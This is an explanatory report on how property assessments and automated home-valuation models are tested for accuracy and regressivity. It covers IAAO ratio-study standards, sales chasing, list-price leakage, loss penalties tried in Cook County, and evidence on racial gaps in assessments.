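The effect is smaller when homes vary more in value. If the more expensive pair in the example were worth $1.6 million each, the slope using the sale price alone would be −0.006 instead of −0.053. IAAO advises testing for regressivity across large areas, and considers the test less meaningful where prices span a narrow range. Acevedo Villena and colleagues warn that neither a negative nor a flat trend against sale price by itself establishes whether valuations are fair relative to market value. This complicates the evidence that cheap homes are overvalued, but it isn't a good reason to dismiss a large and consistent pattern.

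### Adopted and proposed ranges

The 2013 ranges currently apply. For houses, the 2026 draft would change them only slightly but would change which statistic matters most.

| Statistic | 2013 standard (adopted) | May 2026 draft (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| COD, older or mixed houses | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| COD, newer or similar homes | 5 to 10 | 4 to 10 |
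| PRD | 0.98 to 1.03 | Same range, supplementary measure |
| PRB | −0.05 to 0.05 | Same range, supplementary measure |
| VEI | Not included | −10% to 10%, main test of regressivity |

IAAO released a first draft of its new Ratio Studies standard in August 2025. According to IAAO's summary of the changes (2026), members objected that the VEI should not be the only measure of regressivity discussed, and the May 2026 version restored the others in a supporting role. Members had until the end of that month to comment. IAAO's *New draft Ratio Studies standard exposed* (2026) confirms that the 2013 version remains the recommended guidance until the board approves a final text. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board had not done so by late July and that the committee was preparing a third version for comment. The VEI and its value proxy had drawn the most feedback.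 The board's consensus was that the VEI is the preferred method but that offices can use other measures.

IAAO's standards are voluntary, but states can give them legal force. The Indiana Administrative Code incorporates the 2013 version of the ratio study standard by reference (*"IAAO Standard on Ratio Studies" defined*). The Idaho State Tax Commission (2026) uses 90 percent confidence intervals to test the overall level of assessments in each category of property. If a category fails, the state can adjust its values the following year, unless a follow-up study finds the new values acceptable.

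Allowing for sampling error makes it harder to fail an office with few sales. Under one method in the 2026 draft, with a COD limit of 15, an office with 1,000 sales fails above 15.6, while an office with 30 sales fails only above 18.2.

### Sales chasing

An office that expects to fail a ratio study can quickly improve its statistics by sales chasing, which means adjusting the values of the recently sold homes in the study toward their sale prices and leaving the values of other homes unchanged.

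Suppose each of the five homes in the first table has an identical neighbor that did not sell, and the office assigned both the same value. After the sales, the office moves the value of each sold home halfway to its sale price. For example, home A goes from $120,000 to $110,000, and home E goes from $460,000 to $480,000.

| | COD | PRD |
|---|---|---|
| All ten homes, before the change | 8.2 | 1.047 |
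| Five sold homes, after the change | 4.1 | 1.023 |
| Five unsold neighbors, after the change | 8.2 | 1.047 |

(The unsold neighbors' figures use the prices of their identical twins. In a real ratio study, nobody has those prices.)

The office now passes the PRD test, but the owners of unsold homes are no better off. The change is also unfair to home A's neighbor, who has an identical house but now has a tax bill about 9 percent higher than home A's.

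The COD of 4.1 is suspiciously low. Buyers and sellers don't agree on prices consistently enough for values to match them that closely without being adjusted toward them, except where homes are nearly identical or the market is very stable. IAAO's ranges therefore have a lower limit, and IAAO treats a COD below it as a warning sign. An office could avoid the warning by moving each value 38 percent of the way to the price instead of halfway, which would produce a COD of 5.1 and a PRD of 1.029, both acceptable.

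IAAO describes several ways to detect sales chasing. One is to compare how much the values of sold and unsold homes changed since the previous year. Sales chasing is likely if the difference between the typical changes is statistically significant and greater than 5 percentage points, as it could be if sold homes rose 10 percent and unsold ones 4 percent. But this comparison would miss the invented case. The values of the sold homes changed by −8.3, −3.7, 0, +2.6 and +4.3 percent, so their median change is zero, the same as for their neighbors. To detect it, the analyst would have to compare the full distributions and notice that the values of four of the five sold homes changed while none of the neighbors' did.

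A second check is to count the ratios within 2 percent of the average. If a COD of 4 is the lowest an office could plausibly achieve, no more than about 32 percent of the ratios should be that close. A larger share suggests that someone has adjusted the values to match the prices. The method needs more than 30 sales, and a high share calls for further investigation before anyone concludes that chasing occurred.

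The most reliable test probably uses sales that the office could not have known about when it set its values. If the office can't change values after a certain date, except on appeal, a study of sales after that date, with prices adjusted for market movement, should give about the same results as a study of earlier sales. If the earlier results are much better, the analyst should discard them and keep the later results.

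A model can produce the same distortion without anyone intending it. A boosted-tree model that has trained on a home's sale tends to value that home closer to its sale price than it would value an identical unsold home. IAAO notes that such overfitting can have the same practical effect as sales chasing. Cook County retrains its final model on every available sale, which makes good use of the data, but only later sales can then fairly test the model's values.

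### Asking prices

Most AVM companies have no power to change assessments, but their models can benefit from a different kind of advance knowledge, called list-price leakage. When an owner lists a home for sale, the asking price becomes public. The owner and usually an agent have seen the inside of the house, and most homes sell for close to the asking price, so a model that includes that price has a good approximation of the sale price before it is tested.

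Zillow discloses that its estimates for listed homes use listing data, and it publishes separate error rates for listed and unlisted homes. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?* (2026), a guide for sellers in Naperville, Illinois, reports median errors of 1.78 percent for listed homes and 7.20 percent for unlisted ones, based on figures Zillow updated in August 2026. Zillow's more detailed tables from July 2025 show similar rates.

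| Zillow's figures, July 2025 | Listed homes | Unlisted homes |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of sale price | 84% | 39% |
| Within 10% of sale price | 95% | 63% |
| Within 20% of sale price | 99% | 83% |
| Homes with an estimate | 1.9 million | 116.3 million |

Fewer than 2 percent of the homes with an estimate are listed for sale, and the estimates are more accurate for those homes. The gap in accuracy between listed and unlisted homes is largest where homes are hard to value. In Pittsburgh, the median error was 11.4 percent for unlisted homes and 2.4 percent for listed ones. In Las Vegas, it was 4.3 percent and 1.2 percent. If Pittsburgh's homes are hard to value because its records are poor or its houses unusual, the asking price makes up for most of the difficulty.

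An older test shows the effect on the same homes. Zillow's *Putting Accuracy in Context* compared 1.95 million sales from 2016 with the Zestimates and asking prices at two points in time.

| Median absolute error | At first listing | Just before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Zestimate | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| Asking price | 4.2% | 2.7% |

The Zestimate's error fell by more than half while each home was on the market. Even then, a program that repeated the current asking price would have been more accurate. Zillow has since replaced its model, so these error rates are out of date, but the comparison still shows why the date of the estimate matters.

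An estimate of what a listed home will sell for should use all the available information, including the asking price. But the resulting error rate doesn't show how well the model values unlisted homes, and the estimate isn't an independent check on the asking price. A buyer who compares a $325,000 asking price with a Zestimate that already reflects it is partly comparing the price with itself.

To keep the asking price from influencing the estimate, a tester has to record the estimate before the home is listed. One way is to save the model's values for every home in an area on a certain date, wait for some of those homes to go on the market and sell, and compare the sale prices with the saved values. The tester should then adjust for any market movement in between, or report it as part of the error. Ordinary holdout tests don't solve the problem, because a held-out home's features can still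 include its asking price. Using only sales too recent to appear in public records doesn't solve it either, since the listing may have been public for months.

Saving estimates when they are published is safer than looking them up later. Zillow occasionally recalculates past Zestimates when it upgrades its model. Zillow says it uses only information known before each date, but the recalculated values are still not the ones people saw.

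### Homes that do not sell

Even an estimate saved before the listing can be tested only if the home eventually sells. The error rate for unlisted homes is therefore calculated from the minority that later sold, and is less informative about estimates for a house that one family has owned for 40 years.

Suppose a county has 2,000 newer homes and 8,000 older ones, and a model values 90 percent of the newer homes and 60 percent of the older ones to within 10 percent of market value. If 300 of each sell, 75 percent of the estimates for the sold homes will be that close, compared with 66 percent for all homes in the county. An analyst who knows the mix of homes can correct the figure by calculating accuracy for each group and weighting it by the group's share of the county's homes.

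That correction works only for differences that appear in the records, so it misses unrecorded repairs that owners make before selling. The model may also have details of the sold homes' condition from their listings. IAAO warns that using these details makes the sold homes less representative if the office lacks the same details for unsold homes.

Removing unusual sales from a study can bias it too. If an analyst dropped home A from the first table as an outlier, because its ratio of 1.20 is well above the others, the COD would fall from 8.2 to 5.4 and the PRD from 1.047 to 1.020. The office would then pass, because the study would no longer include the cheap home that the office had overvalued most. IAAO says analysts should first check outliers for errors and never remove them just to improve the statistics.

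To test its values for unsold homes directly, an office needs a substitute for the sale price. It can hire appraisers to value a random sample, or build a second, independent AVM and compare the two sets of values. Appraisals are expensive, and two models' values are often closer to each other than to market prices. IAAO therefore recommends that the second model use a different statistical method, and ideally that a separate team build it. Neither precaution helps when the records omit a defect, such as a leaking roof.

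## Why do models overvalue cheap homes, and can this be corrected?

A model gives the same estimate to a house with a new kitchen and one with a leaking roof if their records are identical. If the first sells for $340,000 and the second for $260,000, the best single estimate is about $300,000. The ratio of estimate to sale price is then 0.88 for the first house and 1.15 for the second. The model therefore overvalues the cheaper house without having any rule about cheap homes.

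Berry (2021), in *Reassessing the Property Tax*, describes the extreme case of an assessor who knows nothing about the homes that didn't sell and can do no better than value each of them at the average price. This overvalues every home worth less than the average and undervalues every home worth more. Real assessors know more, so the effect is weaker, but some of it remains as long as buyers can see things that the records omit.

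### The size of the effect

The strength of the effect depends on R², the share of the variation in prices that a model explains. An R² of 0 means the model explains none of it, and an R² of 1 means its estimates match every price. The derivation is short if R² refers to the logarithm of price. Split each log price into the model's best prediction and an unexplained part, *u*:

ln(price) = ln(estimate) + *u*

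The log of the valuation ratio is ln(estimate) − ln(price), which is just −*u*. If the estimate is the best possible prediction from the records, *u* is unrelated to it, because any remaining relationship would allow a better prediction. The slope of the log ratio on the log price is therefore:

slope = −variance of *u* ÷ variance of ln(price) = −(1 − R²)

Acevedo Villena and colleagues prove the underlying result for any best prediction, regardless of method. The table shows what the slope means for two homes, one selling for four times as much as the other.

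| R² for log price | Slope | Average ratio of the more expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 75% lower |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 50% lower |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 24% lower |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 13% lower |
| 1 | 0 | The same |

An R² of 0.8 would be respectable for many assessors. If the middle of the market is $300,000, a model with that R² values homes that sell for $150,000 at about $172,300 on average, and homes that sell for $600,000 at about $522,300.

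These errors affect tax bills. Smith and colleagues show that, when there are no exemptions, a home's valuation ratio equals the owner's effective tax rate divided by the official rate. If the owners of one home at each price must pay $7,500 between them, their bills would be $1,500 and $6,000 with correct values, but are about $1,860 and $5,640 with the model's values. The owner of the cheaper home pays 24 percent too much, and the other owner pays 6 percent too little.

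That calculation treats the sale price as the home's true value. But *u* combines real value that the records miss, such as the kitchen and the roof, with luck in the sale, and luck can make even correct valuations look regressive. If *u* were all luck, the slope would still be −0.2 even though the tax bills were fair. The overcharge would be real if *u* were all unrecorded value.

Most cases must lie somewhere between. Suppose R² is 0.8 and half of the unexplained variance is luck in the sale price. Measured against true value, the slope is then −0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about −0.11, and a home worth four times as much as another has a ratio about 14 percent lower, instead of 24 percent lower. Nobody can observe the split directly, so the dispute over whether assessments are really regressive is largely about how noisy sale prices are.

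### Regressivity in US assessments

US assessments are more regressive than the example's R² of 0.8 would produce. Berry analyzed 26 million residential sales from 2007 to 2016, excluding California, where offices reassess a home when it sells. Comparing properties in the same county and year, he found a slope of −0.34. For effective tax rates, the slope within a jurisdiction was −0.37, so the rate falls about 23 percent each time the price doubles. Owners in the cheapest tenth of homes paid more than twice the rate of owners in the most expensive tenth. Smith and colleagues, using a different set of sales from 2018 to 2023, found a negative slope in 98 percent of counties.

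Random variation in sale prices pushes all these slopes downward. Berry estimated the size of this effect by treating the existing assessments as perfect and adding random noise to them to create artificial sale prices. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the price produced a slope of only −0.02. Matching the slope in the real data required noise of 35 to 40 percent. At that level, a home worth $300,000 would routinely sell for under $200,000 or over $400,000, which is hard to believe of ordinary sales.

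A second test used 1.7 million properties that sold twice, at least three years apart. The first price predicted the second much better than the assessment did, so the first buyers evidently knew something about these homes that the assessors did not. If the gap between the first price and the assessment were pure luck, the first price would not have helped predict the second once the assessment was known.

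In his third, less one-sided test, Berry replaced each home's sale price with the median home value in its Census tract, which one buyer's luck can't affect. The slope was negative in 1,701 of 1,749 counties with sale prices, but in 1,193 with tract values. Only 648 of those 1,193 negative slopes were statistically significant, and another 172 counties had significantly positive slopes. The tract test misses any regressivity within a tract, so it probably understates the problem, just as the sale-price test overstates it. On this evidence, between 68 and 97 percent of the counties had regressive assessments.

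Amornsiripanitch (2022), in *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, gives noise, meaning errors in sale prices, a much larger role. Using an instrumental variable, a quantity that moves with a home's value but is unrelated to luck in its sale, he attributed a large portion of the pattern to this noise. He attributed 60 percent of the remainder to valuation methods that ignore features buyers pay for and 40 percent to infrequent revaluation. A 2021 draft of the paper had attributed 30 percent of the whole observed pattern to valuation methods and less than 10 percent to infrequent revaluation, so the exact split is uncertain.

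Part of the disagreement with Berry may be about what counts as noise. If an instrument doesn't track a home's hidden features, the method counts their effect on the price as error, along with luck. For the owner of the house with the leaking roof, that effect isn't error, because the roof really does make the house worth less. Both authors still conclude that noise doesn't explain the whole problem, and that much of the rest comes from information missing from the valuations. Berry found that assessed values explained on average only 46 percent of the variation in sale prices within a county. In his simulations with 10 percent noise, they explained 97 percent.

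### Adding information

If missing information causes the problem, better data should make assessments both more accurate and less regressive. Smith and colleagues tested this by building two models for each of 2,059 counties. The first used three features of each property, typically ones such as floor area, construction quality and age. The second used every feature available for that county, which added one to 12 more. Both models used LASSO, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors, often to zero.

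Adding features to the model significantly changed both accuracy and regressivity in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The claim that the two gains coincide more than 99 percent of the time is based only on these 908 counties. In the other 1,151, the extra features made no significant difference to one or both measures.

A three-feature model is easy to beat, so the researchers also started from the assessments counties actually use. For 1,619 counties in states that don't cap annual assessment increases, they trained a model to predict sale prices from the existing assessed value and the date of sale. They then added Census data on the surrounding block group, such as education, income, age and unemployment. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

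Accuracy and regressivity both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of them, about 14 percent of all the counties tested, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened. In Franklin County, Ohio, the average error fell by 4.4 percentage points and the price-related differential (PRD), a measure of regressivity, fell by 0.016. In Queens, New York, one of the nine, the error fell by 0.9 points but the PRD rose by 0.003. Across all the counties, Census data tended to lower the estimates for cheap homes and raise those for expensive ones, and it reduced errors most for the cheapest and most expensive homes.

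These before-and-after comparisons are more reliable than the slopes. Both tests include the same lucky and unlucky sales, so subtracting one slope from the other mostly cancels their effect.

Accuracy and fairness do not necessarily improve together. In Cook County, for example, owners in the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as those in the cheapest fifth between 2021 and 2023. An appeal that corrects a real overvaluation makes assessments more accurate. But most of these corrections lower the values of expensive homes, so they can also make assessments more regressive.

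A model can do the same thing on its own. Smith and colleagues work out the condition. If two models have the same average error in log price, the change in slope between them is:

change in slope = (change in variance of log estimates − change in mean squared log error) ÷ (2 × variance of log prices)

Suppose the variance of log prices is 0.50. An old model's log estimates have a variance of 0.45 and a mean squared error of 0.10, so the slope of its log error against log price is −0.15. A new model cuts the mean squared error by 20 percent, to 0.08, but its estimates are bunched closer to the middle of the market, with a variance of 0.38, and its slope is −0.20. The new model is more accurate but noticeably more regressive. Adding a useful feature rarely has this result, because the feature helps the model tell cheap homes from expensive ones and so spreads the estimates out.

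### Changing the model

Acevedo Villena and colleagues compared two valuation methods using nearly the same information from Cook County. They trained a linear regression and a boosted-tree model on the same sales and tested both on 38,290 held-out sales.

| Held-out sales | Linear regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| R² for price in dollars | 0.799 | 0.894 |
| Average absolute error | 24.1% | 21.2% |
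| Coefficient of dispersion (COD) | 24.7 | 21.6 |
| Price-related bias (PRB) | −0.016 | −0.091 |
| Price-related differential (PRD) | 1.042 | 1.069 |
| Vertical equity indicator (VEI) | −11.6% | −26.5% |
| Slope of log ratio on log price | −0.092 | −0.150 |

The boosted trees were clearly both more accurate and more regressive than the regression. The pattern was the same on 2025 sales, where the PRB was −0.106 for the boosted trees and −0.029 for the regression.

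This doesn't necessarily contradict the national study, because the two projects changed different things. Smith and colleagues added data while keeping the method fixed. The Cook County researchers compared two methods using nearly the same data, but they processed the features differently for each, so the gap in results doesn't purely reflect the choice of method.

The formula for the change in slope implies that the regression's estimates were more spread out than those of the boosted trees, because its mean squared log error was about 24 percent higher and yet its slope was flatter. The small difference in the two models' average errors doesn't change this. A likely reason for the wider spread is that a linear equation keeps adding the same percentage for each further increase in a feature, even for very unusual homes. A tree can only assign values based on groups of homes in its training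 data, which tends to pull extreme estimates toward the middle.

The regression's good PRB also makes it look better than it was. Its PRD was outside IAAO's adopted range, and its VEI was outside the proposed one. Both models strongly overvalued the cheapest homes, but the regression's ratios followed a curve as prices rose. PRB fits a straight line to the ratios, and that line can be nearly flat even when the ratios at the bottom of the market are far too high. Instead of PRB, Smith and colleagues used the PRD, the slope and an index of how assessed value is distributed across homes. The regression still did better on the PRD and the slope, but its lead looks much larger on PRB than on either of those.

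The boosted trees' regressivity was mostly confined to the cheapest homes. The median ratio was 1.15 in the lowest-valued tenth of homes and between 0.91 and 0.96 in every other tenth. So the typical moderately cheap home was valued at about the same ratio as the typical expensive one.

Smith and colleagues recommend that assessors adopt tree-based models, which is still reasonable advice for an office that relies on crude valuation tables. But the Cook County results are a good reason to check regressivity separately after the switch. These results don't show that machine learning is inherently regressive, because training minimized squared log error, which has no separate penalty for errors that vary systematically with price.

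### Penalties in training

Acevedo Villena and colleagues therefore changed what the boosted trees minimize. Their first method adds a penalty for the pattern itself. It starts with the covariance between errors and prices:

*C* = average of (ln(estimate) − ln(price)) × (ln(price) − average ln(price))

The first factor is positive when the model overvalues a home, and the second is negative when the home is cheaper than average. A home that sells for half the central price has a second factor of −0.69. If the model overvalues it by 0.1 in logs, or roughly 10 percent, it contributes −0.069 to the average. An equal undervaluation of a home at twice the central price also contributes −0.069. Overvaluing cheap homes and undervaluing expensive ones therefore both make *C* negative. Training minimizes:

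loss + (*ρ* ÷ 2) × *C*²

Here the loss is the usual mean squared log error and *ρ* sets the strength of the penalty. When *C* is negative, the penalty pushes estimates down for training sales below the central price and up for those above it. The calculation uses sale prices only during training, so the finished model can still value a home that hasn't sold.

The second method gives more weight to errors at the two ends of the market:

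weighted loss = average of [1 + *ρ* × (ln(price) − average ln(price))²] × (ln(estimate) − ln(price))²

If the central price is $300,000 and *ρ* is 1, an error on a $300,000 home has a weight of 1. The weight rises to 1.48 for a home at $150,000 or $600,000, and to 2.92 at $75,000 or $1.2 million. The two methods are related, because the added term in the weighted loss can never be smaller than *C*². But the weighted loss counts every error regardless of direction, whereas errors in opposite directions can cancel out in *C*, leaving nothing to penalize.

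The researchers tried 82 strengths of each method and chose among them using only older sales. The table compares two of the selected versions with the same model trained without a penalty, and with a simple rescaling described below. (The unpenalized PRB here is −0.088 instead of −0.091 because the software runs slightly differently with a custom loss.)

| | No penalty | Covariance penalty | Weighted loss | Rescaling only |
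|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRB, held-out sales | −0.088 | −0.066 | −0.045 | −0.066 |
| PRB, 2025 sales | −0.103 | −0.079 | −0.062 | −0.081 |
| VEI, held-out sales | −26.2% | −18.6% | −12.6% | −19.1% |
| VEI, 2025 sales | −28.4% | −19.9% | −15.3% | −21.4% |
| R² for price, held-out sales | 0.893 | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.900 |
| R² for price, 2025 sales | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.911 |

The weighted loss reduced PRB by 49 percent on held-out sales and by 39 percent on 2025 sales. It also raised the typical log error (the root mean squared error) by 3.1 percent and 1.7 percent, respectively. The covariance penalty reduced PRB by about half as much on held-out sales, with almost no change in log error.

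R² in dollars rose slightly even though the weighted loss made log errors worse. Expensive homes dominate squared errors in dollars, and the original model undervalued most of them, so both methods improved R² by raising those estimates. When the researchers first corrected the overall level of the estimates, the gain in R² shrank or reversed. This suggests that dollar accuracy stayed about the same.

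In a separate test on eight other counties, the researchers set each penalty to reduce the slope by a quarter on older sales. On 2025 sales, the median reduction in PRB was 62 percent for the covariance penalty and 64 percent for the weighted loss. The increase in error varied widely. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the weighted loss moved PRB from −0.082 to 0.007 but increased log error by 11.1 percent.

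### Rescaling and its limits

An office could get much of this benefit without retraining anything. Rescaling takes the finished estimates and moves each one farther from the center:

new ln(estimate) = average ln(price) + *b* × (ln(estimate) − average ln(price))

The figures in the table use a *b* of 1.027. With a center of $300,000, this lowers an estimate of $172,300 to about $169,700 and raises one of $522,300 to about $530,300. These small changes reduced PRB on held-out sales by 25 percent, almost exactly as much as the covariance penalty did. Acevedo Villena and colleagues prove that in a linear model the covariance penalty is equivalent to rescaling, and in their tests moderate penalties on boosted trees behaved in much the same way. Combining the weighted loss with rescaling did better than either alone, with a PRB of −0.024 on held-out sales and −0.041 on 2025 sales. Both figures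 are within IAAO's range, though the PRD was still too high.

Removing the slope entirely reduced accuracy much more. It required a *b* of about 1.16, which lowered R² on held-out sales from 0.893 to 0.806 and raised the average error from about $76,000 to $87,000.

The earlier example shows why. With an R² of 0.8, a flat slope requires a *b* of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and the mean squared log error rises by a quarter. Homes with records that typically go with a price of $600,000 were valued at that price by the original model, and rescaling raises their value to about $713,500. Homes with records typical of a $150,000 price fall to about $126,100. The slope against sale price is now flat, but an owner in the first group can correctly point out that similar homes sell for far less than the assessment.

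There are two reasonable ideas of fairness, and a model with incomplete information can't satisfy both. One is that homes that sell for the same price should have the same average value. The other is that homes with the same records should have a value equal to their average price. How far an office should correct its estimates depends on how much of the unexplained part of the price is luck. If it were all luck, the original estimates would be right and any correction would make them worse. If it were half luck, a *b* of 1.125 would be enough in this example.

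For Cook County, luck is probably the smaller part of the model's error. The unpenalized model's typical log error was 0.289, and if luck in a sale has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, it accounts for only an eighth of the squared error. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has measured the noise in the county's sale prices, but it suggests that a moderate correction moves the values in the right direction. New information is still better where an office can get it, because it reduces the errors instead of redistributing them.

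### Patterns behind a flatter slope

A better average slope can leave the worst errors almost unchanged. Acevedo Villena and colleagues sorted the held-out sales by price into 30 equal groups. In the cheapest group, the median ratio was still 1.53 with the weighted loss and 1.67 with the covariance penalty. A home in that group that sold for $60,000 would typically be valued at more than $90,000. Some of these prices must be unusually low by chance. Others probably reflect damage that the county's records don't show, and changing the loss can't supply that information.

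Stronger penalties can also create new errors. With the weighted loss at about ten times the selected strength, PRB on 2025 sales was 0.000 and the VEI was −2.0 percent, both close to perfect. But the cheapest homes were still overvalued, some lower- and middle-priced homes now had ratios well below 1, and the ratios rose again for more expensive homes. An office that looked only at PRB would conclude that it had solved the problem, even though owners of homes priced a little above the cheapest were getting a discount that owners of the cheapest homes were not.

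A single countywide penalty can't correct each area by the right amount. The researchers compared average ratios across the county's 38 townships. On 2025 sales, the original model gave cheaper townships higher ratios, and the weighted loss reduced that difference by about half. On held-out sales, the difference was already small, and the weighted loss reversed it, giving more expensive townships the higher ratios.

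Cook County's office added the covariance penalty to its public code in July 2026, as an option analysts can switch on. The published results come from a reconstruction of the county's system, not from assessments that owners have received. The researchers plan to test the penalty in the office's own workflow, and they don't recommend a particular strength.

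## Do the models repeat racial disparities in the housing market?

Black and Hispanic homeowners in the United States own cheaper homes, on average, than white homeowners, so a model that overvalues cheap homes tends to overvalue theirs. People who call AVMs racially biased may mean several different things, each of which needs its own evidence. Some mean that a model's errors, in either direction, are larger in Black neighborhoods. Others mean that the model consistently overvalues or undervalues one group's homes. Still others accept that a model predicts sale prices accurately, but object that discrimination has lowered those prices.

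A model can accurately estimate unfair prices without having either of the other faults. Suppose two neighborhoods have equally good houses and services, and a house in either would sell for $300,000 if buyers ignored race. But many buyers avoid the mostly Black neighborhood, so houses there sell for $240,000. Because of small mistakes in the records, the model values one house in each neighborhood 5 percent too high and another 5 percent too low.

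| | Mostly white neighborhood | Mostly Black neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Price if buyers ignored race | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Actual sale price | $300,000 | $240,000 |
| Model's two estimates | $285,000 and $315,000 | $228,000 and $252,000 |
| Average size of error | 5% | 5% |
| Average error, counting direction | 0% | 0% |

A tester who compares the estimates with sale prices would find them equally accurate across the neighborhoods, even though they reproduce the full $60,000 effect of discrimination.

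### Larger errors in majority-Black neighborhoods

Much of the evidence on the size of errors comes from the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, DC. According to the trade magazine MReport, its researchers found in December 2020 that AVM errors were larger relative to sale prices in majority-Black neighborhoods than in majority-white ones. DS News, describing the institute's work on Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, reported that the errors were larger in dollars in the majority-white neighborhoods. Both findings can be true because prices differ so much. A $15,000 error is 13 percent of a $115,000 price but less than 4 percent of a $415,000 one.

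Zhu, Neal and Young (2024), in *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, examined about 62,600 home sales from 2018 in the Atlanta and Memphis areas, using estimates from an unnamed vendor. The average absolute error was 36.3 percent in majority-Black neighborhoods and 13.8 percent in majority-white ones. A few enormous errors probably raise both averages, so the typical error was likely much smaller. The researchers then measured how much of the gap remained as they controlled for more factors.

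| Factors held constant | Extra error in majority-Black neighborhoods |
|---|---|
| County only | 21.0 percentage points |
| Also the home's value | 4.8 |
| Also how varied the neighborhood's homes are | 4.0 |
| Also income, distressed sales, gentrification, turnover and number of households | 3.6 |
| Also the home's exterior condition | 3.5 |

Most of the gap disappears in a comparison of similarly priced homes, partly because the same dollar error is a larger percentage of a lower price. The 21-point gap is still the relevant one for a lender deciding how far to trust an AVM in a given neighborhood. The lender will reject more estimates as too uncertain where errors are larger, and more owners there will have to wait for an appraisal. The smaller gaps among similarly priced homes are better evidence on whether race matters apart from price, though they may understate its role if segregation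 helped to lower the prices.

The condition ratings came from a company that grades roofs, yards and driveways from aerial photographs. In Atlanta, it rated 46 percent of homes in majority-Black neighborhoods as poor, compared with 34 percent in majority-white ones. Errors were 4.35 points larger for homes in poor condition than for similar homes in good condition, but condition explained almost none of the remaining racial gap. Condition data might still improve an AVM. The researchers didn't test this, since they used the ratings only to analyze the vendor's errors and did not add them to its model.

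Zhu and colleagues also trained boosted trees to predict the size of the AVM's error, then relabeled every majority-Black neighborhood in the test data as majority-white. The predicted error fell from 36.2 to 31.2 percent. They take this as a sign that historic racism could be a key factor. The test shows that the label carries information the other variables miss, but it can't identify the cause. Unrecorded differences inside the homes could produce the same drop.

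The Atlanta and Memphis study found no consistent difference between Black and white neighborhoods in the direction of the models' errors. But it measured direction in dollars, which can hide a tendency to overvalue or undervalue homes in percentage terms. If a model overvalues a $50,000 home by $20,000 and undervalues a $200,000 home by $20,000, the average dollar error is zero, but the average percentage error is +15 percent.

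A neighborhood can benefit from automated estimates even when they are less accurate there, because its buyers and sellers may otherwise have even less information. Fu, Huang, Mehta, Singh and Srinivasan studied 4,027 homes listed in Pittsburgh in 2019, in work summarized in NYU Stern's *Zillow’s Zestimate*. Zestimates were less accurate in poor neighborhoods, but the researchers concluded that those neighborhoods gained more from them because buyers and sellers there had been more uncertain about values. Across all neighborhoods, they estimated that Zestimates raised sellers' profits by 4.36 percent and buyers' surplus by 5.94 percent. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what a home is worth to its buyer and what the buyer pays, can't be observed directly, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how people decide. The study compares neighborhoods by income in a single city, so it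 is only indirect evidence about race.

### Assessments that lean one way

The evidence of a consistent lean is much stronger for property tax. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *The Assessment Gap*, studied 6.9 million homes outside California, identifying owners' race from mortgage records. They compared owners only within areas where every home faces the same set of local governments. Their basic equation is:

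ln(assessment) − ln(sale price) = average for the area and year + difference by race + error

The ratio of assessment to price was 12.7 percent higher for Black owners than for white owners, and 9.8 percent higher for Black and Hispanic owners together. On a $207,000 home, these gaps cost the owner roughly $300 to $390 a year. In separate estimates for 671 counties, the gap for Black owners was positive and statistically significant in 391 and negative and significant in eight.

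Just over half of the gap arises between neighborhoods. Assessments and market prices agree fairly well on what a home's own features are worth, but prices respond much more than assessments do to the home's surroundings. An office that gives too little weight to location will overvalue homes where buyers pay less for the location and undervalue homes where they pay more. In a segregated city, those errors fall along racial lines. Even among neighborhoods with similar home values, the gap widened as the Black or Hispanic share of residents rose, so low home values don't fully explain it.

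The rest of the gap appears between close neighbors. Within areas of 600 to 3,000 people, Black owners' ratios were still 5.9 percent higher. Appeals probably contribute. In Cook County, Black and Hispanic owners appealed less often than white owners, won less often when they did, and usually got smaller reductions when they won.

Lower sale prices for Black sellers could produce the same ratios even if the assessments were right. Avenancio-León and Howard checked this with homes that had sold more than once and found that Black and Hispanic sellers received 2 to 3 percent more. That rules out one explanation for the assessment gap, but it doesn't show that prices are free of discrimination. A home stays in the same neighborhood from one sale to the next, so the test can't detect a discount that applies to the whole neighborhood.

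The study also can't show that AVMs in particular are to blame. Large offices generally use them or similar methods, but the data also cover places with cruder systems, and the study can't distinguish a model's mistakes from deliberate distortion. Some distortion has been deliberate. Smith and colleagues recount that after Black residents of Edwards, Mississippi, organized boycotts in 1966, the assessor raised the values of Black-owned homes by ten times as much as those of white-owned homes. A better model can help. *Fairness Drift* (Liu 2026) found that Chicago's move to boosted trees weakened the link between assessment ratios and neighborhood racial makeup among equally priced homes, though the estimate is imprecise.

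### Are prices in Black neighborhoods too low?

Researchers at the Brookings Institution estimated in 2018 that homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were worth 23 percent less than similar homes in similar neighborhoods with few or no Black residents, an average loss of $48,000 per home. If that estimate is right, an AVM that predicts prices perfectly would reproduce the whole discount.

The main critics work at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank. In his testimony to Congress, *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions*, Peter (2022) reran the Brookings analysis with its 23 control variables and found a similar gap of about 22 percent. When he added the neighborhood's average credit score, the gap disappeared, and homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were worth 0.3 percent more. He concluded that the original study had confused race with socioeconomic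 status, and noted that among mostly white neighborhoods, homes in poorer ones are similarly discounted relative to those in richer ones.

Brookings' reply, *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*, restates the AEI objection as a claim that homes are worth less because residents can't afford to pay more. The Brookings researchers also criticized the use of the credit score. Peter answers that housing researchers routinely use such scores, and cites a Federal Reserve report that found the inputs to credit scores do not act as substitutes for race.

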